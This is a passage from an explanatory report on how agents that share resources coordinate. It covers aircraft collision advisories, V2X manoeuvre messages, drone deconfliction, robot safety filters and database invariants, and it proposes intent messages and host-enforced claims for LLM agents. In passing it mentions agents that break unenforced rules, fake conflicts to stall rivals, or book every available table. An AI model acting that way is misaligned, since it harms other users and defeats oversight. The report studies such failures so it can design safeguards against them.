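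A written priority may still not be enough. Many pilots don't follow advisories correctly, even though they have training, a legal duty and their own lives at stake. In the group-order experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents mostly broke a house rule they could see but kept to one that the software enforced. The repository should therefore block the conflicting change where it can, leaving compliance to the agent only where it can't.

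The software should also notify the user of the pause automatically, or they may repeat the instruction to proceed, as the Zurich controller did. The Boeing crew's report shows what can happen when that notice depends on a busy participant.

### Can others exploit an agent that yields?

If an agent always gives way, a rival can invent conflicts to keep it waiting, or ignore the protocol and let everyone else move. The reversal logic in TCAS II version 7.1 can accommodate a disobedient crew in much the same way, by redirecting the crew that complied. This is harmless in the air, but if agents shared a budget, it would reward whichever one ignored the protocol.

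One reply is that the duty to yield can be narrow, brief and logged. The duty should depend on a fact the host can check, such as two pending changes to one file, rather than on another agent's claim, and it should cover only that file. An advisory is similarly limited, since it changes an aircraft's vertical speed but not its route.

Even if each pause lasts only 30 seconds, 120 well-timed requests can hold up an agent for an hour. The protocol therefore needs to limit the number of pauses as well as their length, just as TCAS allows only one reversal per encounter after the first advisories. After one pause, a tie-break or a person should settle the dispute.

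A log deters abuse only if someone reads it and can act on it. A host could suspend an account that keeps triggering pauses but never yields. Without a host, nobody has the authority to act on the log. The log also can't identify the culprit if agents can forge messages.

The reply fails when an agent can lose by waiting. An agent that pauses for 30 seconds while booking a clinic's last appointment may lose it to one that doesn't. The host should then freeze the appointment for both agents and allocate it by a separate rule, such as medical urgency or a random draw. An agent that yielded would then be waiting for a decision, not giving up its user's claim.

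## How do cars and drones from different operators share their intentions?

Cars and drones have begun to exchange information about what they are about to do, often with vehicles from competing makers or operators. A TCAS unit receives no such information about the other aircraft's autopilot.

ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by the European telecommunications standards body, describes four classes of coordination. In the first three, vehicles of equal standing report their current state, announce what they plan to do, or agree on what each will do. In the fourth, an authorised sender such as a police car tells other vehicles which manoeuvre to make.

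### Where each car is now

In the United States, cars report their state in the basic safety message. SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, defines the message in standard J2735, the *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024). *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications* (McGurrin, 2013) lists the message's core contents as position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering-wheel angle and vehicle size. A car broadcasts these about ten times a second over roughly 1,000 metres, and less often when the channel is busy. An optional second part of the message can add other data, such as a warning that the antilock brakes have activated.

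The European counterpart, the cooperative awareness message, carries similar data but is sent at a more variable rate. Under ETSI's specification (2026), a car sends a new message when, since the last one, its heading has changed by more than 4°, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. Messages are always between 0.1 and 1 second apart. A car at 120 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.12 seconds, so it sends several messages a second, while a parked car sends one.

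### What each car plans to do

Cars can also broadcast the path they plan to follow over the next few seconds. European awareness messages have an optional field for this, which a car can fill about once a second. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov et al., 2025) simulated how much this helps on a six-lane motorway, where a car that wanted to change lanes could ask the car in its way to slow down. It compared cars that predicted their neighbours' paths by assuming constant speed with cars that had their neighbours' planned paths.

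Knowing the plans raised the share of attempted lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic, mainly because cars with better information avoided requesting manoeuvres that were not going to work. In the denser traffic, failures fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour, while successes rose only from 5.1 to 6.2.

The simulation is close to a best case because it calculated the shared plans with the same model that moved the cars. Real drivers and LLM agents can change their plans.

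### One merge, message by message

The third level is agreement, for which SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) sets out a protocol in the United States. ETSI's study lays the groundwork for a European one. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) built a working version for lane changes, modeled on SAE's protocol. ETSI treats lane changes in the same way as merges.

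Suppose that car A's lane is about to end and car B is just behind it in the next lane. If every message arrives first time, the exchange could go like this:

| Time | Car A | Car B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Sends a Request that names B, identifies the manoeuvre and gives 4 s as the expected finish | |
| 0.1 s | Repeats the Request | Calculates that it can make room without braking hard, and sends a Response that accepts |
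| 0.2 s | Sends a Confirmation | Repeats the Response |
| 0.3 s | Repeats the Confirmation | Begins to slow down and sends its Execution Status |
| 4 s | Checks that the gap is large enough, changes lanes and goes back to sending ordinary Intent messages | Receives A's Intent message and ends the manoeuvre |

B brakes gently for one second, slowing by about 7 km/h, and then holds the lower speed. By the time A moves over, B is about 6 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

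B can refuse by sending an ordinary Intent message instead of a Response within a tenth of a second. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) describes an explicit refusal in SAE's protocol: each participant answers that it agrees or disagrees, and if several cars are involved, one refusal ends the negotiation.

The version that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues built has two time limits. If B hasn't accepted after one second, A stops requesting the lane change. If A still hasn't changed lanes three seconds after the manoeuvre was expected to finish, both cars abandon it. The ordinary traffic rules then apply, and A has to slow down and wait for a gap.

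A car that wants to merge therefore treats silence as a refusal, whereas a TCAS unit that has received no message picks its own direction. The difference makes sense because the car can usually wait, but an aircraft on a collision course can't. Most software agents are more like the car in that they can usually wait.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the manoeuvre will happen. In an earlier simulation, *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) found that the success rate fell from 62% to 27% as traffic became two and a half times as dense. Lost messages caused fewer than one attempt in a thousand to fail. In the densest traffic, about a quarter of attempts failed because the other car was already busy with a different manoeuvre, and nothing stopped the first car from asking repeatedly. Another 48% failed after both cars had agreed, mostly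 because the traffic changed before the first car could move.

In the later simulations, preventing cars from starting a negotiation within 500 metres of another negotiation nearly eliminated the first kind of failure. This resembles making coding agents take turns, and it has the same drawback, because some cars have to wait for manoeuvres that wouldn't have affected them.

For the second kind, the 2026 version added a Cancellation message, which A sends when it no longer has a reason to change lanes. B then stops making room and confirms with an Intent message within a tenth of a second. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues found that Cancellation halved the average time cars spent on manoeuvres that were never completed, which freed the cars for other manoeuvres.

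### Drones file their plans first

Drone operators can settle most conflicts before take-off, which the industry calls strategic deconfliction. The main standard for this is ASTM F3548. Each operator works through a service supplier, a company that manages flight plans, though a large operator can be its own supplier.

A drone's plan consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Dronetalks' *What is an operational intent, and how are they constructed?*, an interview with an engineer at the delivery company Wing, calls these 4D volumes. The blocks must be larger than the drone's expected path, since wind and navigation errors push it off course.

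The suppliers find one another's plans through a shared index, the Discovery and Synchronization Service. The index records roughly where and when each plan applies and which supplier holds it, while the supplier keeps the details. Every plan has a version number that changes whenever the plan does. To file a new plan, a supplier has to list the current version number of every indexed plan that overlaps it. It can get those numbers only by fetching the plans from the other suppliers.

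Suppose a pharmacy and a restaurant both want to fly over the same park just after two o'clock, and they file one second apart:

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | Both suppliers query the index and find no plans for the park |
| 12:00:05 | The pharmacy's supplier files a flight for 14:00–14:10, and the index accepts it |
| 12:00:06 | The restaurant's supplier files a flight for 14:05–14:15, and the index refuses it and names the pharmacy's plan |
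| 12:00:07 | The restaurant's supplier fetches that plan and its version number from the pharmacy's supplier |
| 12:00:08 | The restaurant's supplier moves its route to the far side of the park and files again with the version number, and the index accepts it |

Without the version check, the index would have accepted both original plans, because each supplier had found the park free. If the pharmacy had changed its plan at 12:00:07, just after the restaurant's supplier fetched it, the index would have rejected the old version number and that supplier would have had to fetch the plan again.

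The index checks only that the second supplier has the latest information, and relies on that supplier to keep the two routes far enough apart. InterUSS, an open-source project that maintains software for the standard, has automated tests for the index's check. In one test, a supplier files an overlapping plan without the required version number, and the index has to refuse it and list the conflicting plans.

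The standard drops the version requirement when a supplier reports that a drone has left its planned airspace or has an emergency. This is sensible because refusing the report wouldn't move the drone, and other operators need to know about it. An agent that has already changed something it hadn't claimed should also be able to report the change without meeting the version requirement.

ASTM limits F3548's safety case to strategic deconfliction, so a drone that meets a bird, a helicopter or an unregistered drone needs other protection.

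### Drone deconfliction in use

Competing companies already use this kind of system. In July 2024 the FAA authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly without visual observers in the same airspace near Dallas, using shared traffic-management services to keep their drones apart. In August 2025 the agency proposed national rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, including requirements for strategic deconfliction. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, a notice of planned changes, reports that organisations around the world have tested the standard and that European guidance lists it as a possible way to comply with drone regulations. None of this shows how many collisions the protocol prevents.

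The planned changes also indicate what is missing, since they cover priority, negotiation, fairness, and allowing some overlaps where regulations permit them. When two flights have equal priority, the first to file normally keeps its place, so an operator can gain by filing early and claiming more airspace than it needs. The same rule would reward an AI agent like Hammond and colleagues' restaurant assistant, which booked every table in town.

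### What is decentralized, and what is shared?

Cars broadcast to whoever is in range, so they need no shared service during an encounter, only formats, radio channels and credentials agreed beforehand.

Drone operators keep their own plans and choose their own routes, but they all depend on one index to find each other and to settle which plan came first. Several organisations can run copies of the index, so no single company has to own it, but the copies must stay synchronised. Operators also need a procedure for when the index fails, which ASTM includes in the standard's scope.

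Software agents probably need an index too. A car's radio can reach the vehicles it might hit because they are nearby, but two agents about to edit the same file may run on different continents. They can find each other only through the file, so the index would have to list claims by resource, and the file's host is the obvious choice to run it.

### What would an agent's intent message contain?

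An intent message between agents would need at least five fields, plus the sender's identity and a plan number that others can refer to. The table gives an example for a coding agent and shows whether two common protocols had such fields in their late 2025 versions. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent ask another to do a task.

| Field | Example | MCP | A2A |
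| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource | The function that calculates sales tax | In a tool call's arguments | Only in free-form content |
| Action | Require every caller to supply a country | Partly, as the name and arguments of the tool | Only in free-form content |
| Time window | 14:00 to 14:20 | No | No |
| Expiry | 14:05 unless renewed | Only for how long a server keeps the record of a long task | No |
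| Priority | Routine | Only for how useful a piece of data is to the model | No |

The action field should describe how the change affects other agents. A partner told "Editing lines 40 to 60", the kind of detail agents in CooperBench agreed on, would not know that its own code was about to break.

The time window is when the agent expects to act, and the expiry sets how long others should respect the claim if they hear nothing more. Without an expiry, an agent that crashes could block a file indefinitely. Cars use timeouts for the same reason.

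Priority is the hardest field to trust. An aircraft without engine power has an obvious claim to priority, but an AI agent whose user has typed "urgent" may not. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) tests a system in which one aircraft declares a flight path it must keep and the system tells surrounding aircraft how to move. In simulations of more than 900 forced landings in recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., the system found a workable instruction for all 575 conflicts within 5.7 seconds.

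In ETSI's study, a vehicle needs permission from an authority before it can prescribe manoeuvres to others. Ordinary vehicles can rate each possible path from −1, for the best path they could hope for, to +1, for the greatest sacrifice they would make for another vehicle. ETSI acknowledges that each manufacturer would calculate these ratings differently, so they could only indicate a trend. AI agents competing for a shared resource, such as a budget, would also have a reason to exaggerate. Whoever runs the resource should therefore assign priority and treat an agent's own rating as a request.

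### Could MCP or A2A carry it?

Neither protocol had a standard intent message in those versions. An MCP tool call names an action and usually its target, but the agent sends it to the tool's server when it acts, and other agents don't see it. A2A is closer to the car protocols in one respect, because an agent can reject a task and either side can learn that it was cancelled. But a task is work that one agent wants another to do, not a claim on something both want to use.

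Both protocols allow extra data, so developers could add the five fields without replacing either one. Getting different developers to give the fields the same meaning is harder. If one company's agents treat a claim as a reservation and another's treat it as a courtesy notice, a valid message could still lead to a conflict.

MCP may be the easier place to start, because agents that change a repository through the same MCP server already send it their requests. The server could record claims and refuse changes that conflict with them, even if the agents never message each other. It would still miss changes that people or agents make by another route.

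### When the agent doesn't know its plan

A delivery drone has a route before it takes off, but a coding agent often learns which files it needs to change only after it has started, which is why Nikolaev's more selective system blocked so many runs. Agents also don't always do what they say they will, even over a much shorter horizon, as the Gemini philosophers showed.

An agent that claims more than it expects to need would reduce surprises, much as a drone reserves more airspace than its path takes up. But an agent that claims a whole repository to fix one function makes everyone else wait. Cars instead announce only their next few seconds of movement and send an update when the plan changes. Agents that did the same would make smaller claims, but they may discover a conflict only after an hour of work, which one of them then has to throw away.

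An agent might avoid the worst problems of both approaches by announcing its plans in two stages. At the start, it would forecast what it will probably change, so other agents would know whom to contact but wouldn't be blocked. Just before each change, it would make a firm claim that lasts a few minutes. Nobody has shown that this works for LLM agents, and the forecast would help only if other agents read it.

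European cars automatically send a new message after moving 4 metres. The software around an agent could likewise send the firm claim whenever the agent first tries to edit a new file, so the claim would not have to depend on the model's memory or honesty. If the agent abandons the change, the same software could cancel the claim.

This is easiest for actions that take a single step, such as making a payment or booking an appointment. An agent may start a task before it has chosen which supplier to pay, but the amount and account are settled by the time it calls the payment tool. The software can then hold the payment briefly while it checks for other claims on the same budget.

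## What can be proved about robots that avoid each other without a controller?

Engineers can prove that a group of robots will never collide, even when nobody directs the group and each robot's planning program may issue unsafe commands. This depends on a filter that corrects those commands before the robot carries them out. The proof holds only while the robots meet its assumptions, and it doesn't show that they will reach their destinations.

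### A rule for slowing down in time

The filter uses a safety certificate called a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when two robots are safely apart, zero at the limit and negative when they are too close. The filter is designed to keep *h* from falling below zero. The set of safe states is forward invariant if robots that start in it always stay in it.

Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, give the function for small laboratory robots that set their own velocity. If robots *i* and *j* are at positions *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ and must stay at least a distance *D* apart, then

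*h* = |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ|² − *D*²

The robots may approach each other, but the filter limits how fast *h* can shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The designer chooses the positive constant *γ*. When the robots are far apart, *h* is large and they can approach quickly. As *h* nears zero, the rate at which it may fall also nears zero, so *h* never reaches zero in a finite time. A larger *γ* lets the robots come closer before they have to slow down.

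The rate of change depends on both robots' velocities, *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, so the rule has to be split before each robot can apply it alone. Each takes half:

Robot *i*: 2(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) · *v*ᵢ ≥ −*γh*/2

Robot *j*: 2(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ) · *v*ⱼ ≥ −*γh*/2

The dot products pick out the part of each robot's velocity along the line between them. Adding the two halves gives the original rule. Each half contains only one robot's velocity, so each robot needs to know the other's position but not its velocity or plans. If the robots can measure each other's positions, they don't need to exchange messages.

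Suppose two robots are driving straight at each other, with *D* = 1 metre and *γ* = 1. When they are *d* metres apart, each robot's half of the rule limits its speed to (*d*² − 1) ÷ 4*d* metres per second:

| Distance apart | Maximum speed of each robot |
| --- | --- |
| 5 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

If both robots have a desired speed of 2 metres per second, the filter holds them to these limits. They start 5 metres apart, and the gap shrinks to about 1.5 metres after three seconds and 1.08 metres after five.

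The filter chooses the permitted velocity closest to the one the robot's program requested. A robot whose program requests only 0.5 metres per second can move at that speed until the other robot is about 2.4 metres away. The limit applies only to movement towards the other robot, so the filter doesn't restrict sideways movement.

### Brakes and larger groups

Most robots can't change velocity instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, proved a more general result for any number of robots with limited acceleration. Their certificate compares the speed at which two robots are closing with the highest speed from which they could still stop in time:

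maximum closing speed = √(2 × combined braking × (distance − *D*))

If each robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, two robots 5 metres apart can close at up to 4 metres per second, or 2 metres per second each if they approach at equal speeds. The robots share the braking in proportion to their ability, so one that can brake three times as hard as its neighbour does three-quarters of it. If every robot starts in a safe state and obeys its share of each constraint, no two robots ever come closer than the minimum distance *D*.

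Each robot has to consider only nearby robots, which keeps its calculation small. With 100 robots, the calculation took each robot about 8 milliseconds, compared with 238 milliseconds for one computer handling the whole group.

However, the robots take longer to get past each other without a central computer, because their filters have to intervene earlier. Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots that swapped places across a circle. With central control, the robots had cleared the crowded middle by time step 1,000, while the decentralized run lasted until about step 5,000. The robots also had different control settings in the decentralized run, so the filters may not have caused the whole delay.

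A robot with several neighbours may not be capable of any acceleration that satisfies every constraint. A stricter version of the certificate prevents this by always leaving each robot enough room to stop. In a simulation with two robots, this version overrode the robots' own commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary version.

### What the proof takes for granted

Besides a safe start, the proof has four main premises. For each one, the table shows what could happen to the two robots in the head-on example if it failed.

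| Premise | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| The robots move as the model predicts | A radio fault at 1.5 metres leaves both driving at 0.21 m/s, and they pass the 1-metre limit 1.2 seconds later |
| The robots know their positions accurately | Sensors that overstate the distance by half a metre let the robots come within half a metre of each other |
| The brakes are strong enough | Robots that start at 1.2 m/s, 5 metres apart, and can brake at only 0.2 m/s² are still going at 0.8 m/s when they reach the limit |
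| Every robot runs the filter | One robot keeps coming at 1.2 m/s, and when it is half a metre away the other is backing off at only 0.38 m/s |

The first premise fails even in a laboratory. The Robotarium is a set of small robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology that researchers elsewhere can program over the internet. Its robots moved at 81% to 86% of the speed that the standard model predicted and turned at less than half the predicted rate. Moving too slowly does no harm in the head-on example, but sliding does. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) points out that the original filter didn't allow for wheel slip or lost radio packets, and adds a margin for such disturbances. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) estimates the size of the disturbance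 from the robots' records.

A later paper on the same laboratory, also called *The Robotarium*, reports that 0.76% of 3,402 experiments in a year (about 26) failed and needed a person to step in. These failures include faults of every kind, not just collisions.

Designers can handle position errors by increasing *D* by the largest error they expect. If the errors have no upper limit, designers can guarantee safety only with a given probability, as in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019).

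The last premise is the hardest to meet when the robots have different owners. A robot can treat a neighbour without a filter as a moving obstacle and do all the avoiding itself, but Wang and colleagues assume that such an obstacle keeps a constant velocity. The robot also has to know which neighbours lack the filter. TCAS units broadcast their presence, but the barrier rule gives a robot no way to tell whether another robot runs the same filter.

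An earlier paper by the same team, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), comes closer to the case of robots with different owners, because each robot estimates how its neighbours move instead of knowing this beforehand. The team tested the method on one Magellan Pro robot and three Khepera robots, all of which still ran the filter.

### A conditional promise for cars

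Designers of self-driving cars can't assume that human drivers will follow a formula. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, therefore offers a weaker guarantee. It turns some of the duties of a careful driver into formulas, such as a minimum following distance that leaves a car enough room to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

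Suppose both cars are travelling at 90 km/h and the rear car takes half a second to react, during which it might still accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 4, the minimum distance is about 58 metres. If the rear car is also guaranteed to brake at 8, the minimum is about 16 metres. The proof therefore depends heavily on what the designers assume about brakes.

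If every car follows the rules, none collide. If some cars don't, a car that follows the rules can still be hit, but it won't have caused the collision, as the rules define cause. This is a more realistic guarantee than the barrier filter's when cars can't count on each other to follow the rules.

### Eight drones outdoors

Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulations or indoors, where positions are accurate and radio links are good. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms. Only 8% of them included outdoor experiments, and only 1% included outdoor flights with more than three drones.

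Eight drones flew outdoors using a different kind of check, called reachability analysis. Every half second, each drone calculates a box that should contain all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, with an allowance for GPS error, and broadcasts it. A drone that receives a box overlapping its own brakes and hovers. In the test, a ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. They detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every one.

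The main weakness was the radio, which delivered only about 60% of messages, and a drone that missed one kept flying. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the chance of losing five messages in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so a drone that has time to receive five has about a 99% chance of getting at least one. This assumes that losses are independent, but a hill or a failing radio could block all five. Some messages also took more than two seconds to arrive, which used up over half of the four-second forecast.

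The flights are strong evidence that the system works, but they don't prove that it can't fail. The drones' processors could have handled thousands of neighbours, but their radios had trouble handling seven. Software agents on a good network would lose fewer messages, but they might still leave some unread.

### Why both robots shouldn't dodge fully

Barrier filters mostly slow robots down when they meet head-on, while velocity-obstacle methods steer them around each other. Each robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision in the next few seconds if its neighbour kept its current velocity, then picks a velocity outside that set.

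When both robots do this, they can end up swerving back and forth. Suppose they are approaching head-on and will miss each other only if their sideways velocities differ by at least 0.4 metres per second. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so each swerves to its own left at 0.4, making the difference 0.8. A moment later, each detects that the other's swerve alone is enough and returns to its original course. This puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

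Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha designed reciprocal velocity obstacles in 2008 to stop this. Each robot makes only half of the correction, or 0.2 metres per second in the example. If one of them then went straight again, the difference would be only 0.2, too small to avoid a collision, so both keep to their new course. A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), draws a straight boundary between the velocities that a robot may choose and those it may not. A robot with many neighbours gets one boundary for each, and can quickly find the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

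Like the barrier rule, ORCA relies on each robot to do its half of the avoiding. Wang and colleagues add that velocity-obstacle methods assume constant velocities and unlimited acceleration, which makes them unsuitable for fast manoeuvres.

Two calendar assistants could oscillate in the same way. Each might move its meeting to clear a clash, see that the original slot was free, and move it back. They can't each move halfway, because a meeting is either in the slot or not, so they would need a tie-break to decide which one moves.

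### Safe but stuck

In the head-on example, the two robots end up almost 1 metre apart, facing each other and barely moving. Each could move sideways, but that wouldn't bring it any closer to its program's target velocity, which is straight ahead. The filter therefore keeps them there, so they never collide but also never reach their destinations.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe this deadlock as a balance of forces in which the goal pulls a robot forwards and the certificate pushes it back equally hard. They proved that such states exist and lie exactly on the boundary of the safe set. A follow-up, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), works out how the robots must be arranged when they are deadlocked. Both papers include a decentralized method for resolving deadlock, with a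 proof that it works. In 2019 the team tested their method in simulations with two and three robots and on real robots. They also found that the analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler remedy, based on traffic rules. Their method nudges a robot to its left if it has stopped before reaching its goal. Two robots that face each other then circle clockwise and pass. A random nudge might not work, because both robots could move to the same side and still block each other. Unlike the dining philosophers, these robots can follow identical rules and still separate, because when they are facing, one robot's left is the other's right. But the rule is a convention, and it would fail if one of the robots were built to go right.

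The nudge doesn't help a robot whose neighbours leave it no room to move. It can also leave robots moving around each other without making progress, because the filter has no information about their destinations.

Robots have no room to circle each other in a doorway, so *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) proposes changing their speeds instead. One robot speeds up and the other slows down until the first is going, for example, twice as fast, so that they reach the doorway at different times. This may not work if limited acceleration prevents the robots from changing speed enough.

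A controller makes it easier to guarantee progress. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers warehouse robots in narrow corridors that cross at one point. A central computer collects every robot's position and speed and calculates all the accelerations. It lets only one robot at a time into a zone around the crossing, which is larger when the robots are going faster. For each pair of robots, the operator can set a preference for which one gives way. The preference isn't a fixed order, so the others can adapt if a robot breaks down. The researchers proved that, under stated conditions, the robots neither collide nor deadlock.

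Even the outdoor drones, which detected collisions without a controller, hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. Similarly, AI agents that had paused over a contested appointment would wait for the appointment's host to decide.

### Any program can be the planner

The barrier proof doesn't depend on where a command comes from, because the filter needs only the robots' positions and the requested velocity. It applies the same limit to a careful program, a faulty one or a saboteur. Pickem and colleagues built the Robotarium with this filter because strangers send it code. Every command passes through the filter by default, and several visiting teams ran algorithms that treated robots as points and had no collision avoidance of their own. Visitors can't remove the filter, which runs on the laboratory's server, and they can skip it only if their code first does well enough in simulations.

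A large language model can therefore do the planning without weakening the proof, even if it is slow. The Robotarium's filter checks commands more than 30 times a second, so it could keep a robot safe while a model took ten seconds to plan the next move. The robot might waste those ten seconds, but it wouldn't hit anything as long as the proof's premises held.

*LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025) tested language models as planners with a simpler check. Each simulated robot had its own model, which proposed a target formation and then chose the robot's positions one step at a time. The robots adopted the formation proposed by whichever neighbour was in contact with the most others. Each model had instructions to avoid collisions and to give way to robots farther from their goals.

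Instructions alone did not prevent collisions. When ten robots formed a circle, they collided in four of ten trials with GPT-5, four with Claude 4.5 and six with DeepSeek-R1. Li and Zhou then added an ordinary program that checked the proposed moves. If two moves conflicted, the program had the robot closer to its goal propose another move, up to three times. If the conflict remained, that robot stayed where it was. With this check, there were no collisions in any of the 30 trials.

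The result is good evidence for putting the check outside the model, but it isn't a proof. The program makes the robot without priority stand still, which doesn't prevent a collision if the other robot is heading for that spot, and the program doesn't check again. Li and Zhou acknowledge having no formal guarantee and suggest adding a control barrier function. They also flew the system on real drones, but didn't count the model's response time, which could be more than ten seconds per step.

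Training the model is another option. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained a small model, Qwen-Math-7B, to keep delivery drones apart in simulated traffic. At each step, the model told a drone to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Training on examples of the right answer raised its accuracy from 27% to 88%, and near-collisions fell in all three test scenarios:

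| Scenario | Near-collisions per run, before and after training | Drones that finished without one, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.5 → 1.0 | 12% → 77% |
| B | 3.4 → 1.9 | 20% → 62% |
| C | 4.0 → 1.9 | 5% → 52% |

This is a large improvement, but it still leaves at least one near-collision per run. A larger or newer model would probably do better. The correct answers in training came from if-then rules, and Sharifi and colleagues leave a full comparison with rule-based methods to future work, so it isn't clear what the language model adds.

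They also tried training the model with rewards for good answers. In scenario C, drones trained this way had slightly fewer near-collisions with one another than drones trained on examples (0.6 per run versus 0.8), but more with drones that followed fixed rules (1.7 versus 1.1). With only ten runs per scenario, the first difference could easily be chance, but the pattern is a reason to test agents with agents of other kinds as well as with copies of themselves.

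Neither kind of training limits what the model can do in an unfamiliar situation. These drones had no filter between the model and the flight controls to block a wrong output before the drone acted on it.

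## What counts as a collision between software agents, and which can be ruled out?

Collisions between software agents need a different definition from collisions between robots, and most of it comes from database research. A robot's safety filter works on positions and speeds, but two agents that edit the same repository or spend from the same account have no distance or closing speed between them.

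An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "total spending never exceeds the budget". Two agents collide when each makes a change that would have kept an invariant true by itself, but the two changes together break it. An agent that overspends the budget alone has made an ordinary mistake, whereas agents that collide may both have acted sensibly, just as two aircraft crews who both climb to avoid each other may each have picked a reasonable escape.

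| Collision | Example | Broken invariant | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwritten file | Two agents edit the same version of a file, and the second save erases the first agent's work | Accepted edits survive until someone deliberately removes them | The file's host |
| Double booking | Two assistants book one room for the same hour | A room has at most one booking at a time | The calendar's host |
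| Overspent budget | Two agents spend $60 and $70 from $100 | Spending never exceeds the budget | Whoever runs the account |
| Stale data | An agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June | Every new booking matches the current travel date | A host that knows what the agent relied on |
| Contradictory commitments | One agent promises a customer that a product will stay simple, and another promises a different customer a dozen new features | The company can keep all its promises | A person, perhaps much later |

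*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) uses the flight example to show that a collision doesn't require a malfunction. The agent reads the date, spends several seconds drafting the reservation, and submits it after the date has changed.

Hosts can check files, rooms and budgets against their own records. Promises are much harder to check. A language model might notice that two promises conflict, but no program can reliably find every such conflict.

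### When agents don't need to coordinate

Checking every change against every other agent's plans would be slow, and it often isn't necessary. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out when a system can do without coordination. They use "coordination" to mean that one party has to wait for another, or hear from it, before finishing.

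Suppose each agent works on its own copy of a shared record and checks its changes only against that copy. The system merges the copies later. The changes are *invariant confluent* if any two valid copies that began from the same state, and that agents reached by valid steps, always merge into a valid state. In symbols, with *I* for the invariant and ⊔ for merging:

if *I*(*D*₁) and *I*(*D*₂) are true, then *I*(*D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂) is true

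Bailis and colleagues proved that when this condition holds, some design can let every agent proceed without waiting, keep the invariant true and bring all the copies into agreement. They also proved that no design can do all three when the condition fails.

A shared budget fails the test. Two agents each have a copy of the same $100 balance. One spends $60, leaving $40 in its copy, and the other spends $70, leaving $30. Both copies are valid, but merging the two payments gives a balance of $100 − $60 − $70 = −$30.

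If the system merges the agents' records by keeping whichever balance arrives last, it shows a positive balance of $30 or $40, although $130 has left the account. Database engineers call this a lost update. To avoid it, the system has to record each payment instead of the balance each agent calculated.

Now give each agent an allowance of $50. Each checks only its own allowance, so neither has to know what the other is doing, and together they can't spend more than $100. The price is that some affordable purchases no longer go through:

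| Purchases wanted | One shared $100, agents take turns | $50 allowance each, no waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $45 and $30 | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| $80 and $10 | Both succeed | Only the $10 purchase succeeds |
| $60 and $70 | Whichever comes first succeeds | Neither succeeds |

Agents can recover some of the lost flexibility by transferring allowances. If the second agent gives up $10, the first can make its $60 purchase. The system has to lower one allowance before it raises the other, or the total could briefly exceed $100. The agents coordinate only when one runs short. Database researchers call this method escrow, and it dates from 1986. It suits many small purchases better than a few large ones, because ten agents sharing $100 would start with only $10 each.

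Some agents share a list of bug reports that they can add to but not delete from, and every report must have a title. If one agent adds a report about a crash while another adds one about a typo, the merged list contains both, each with the title it had before the merge. Any number of agents can add reports this way without waiting for one another.

A limit of 50 reports would change the answer. Two agents could each see 49 and add one more. Whether agents must coordinate therefore depends on the rule and the change together, as these cases adapted from Bailis and colleagues show:

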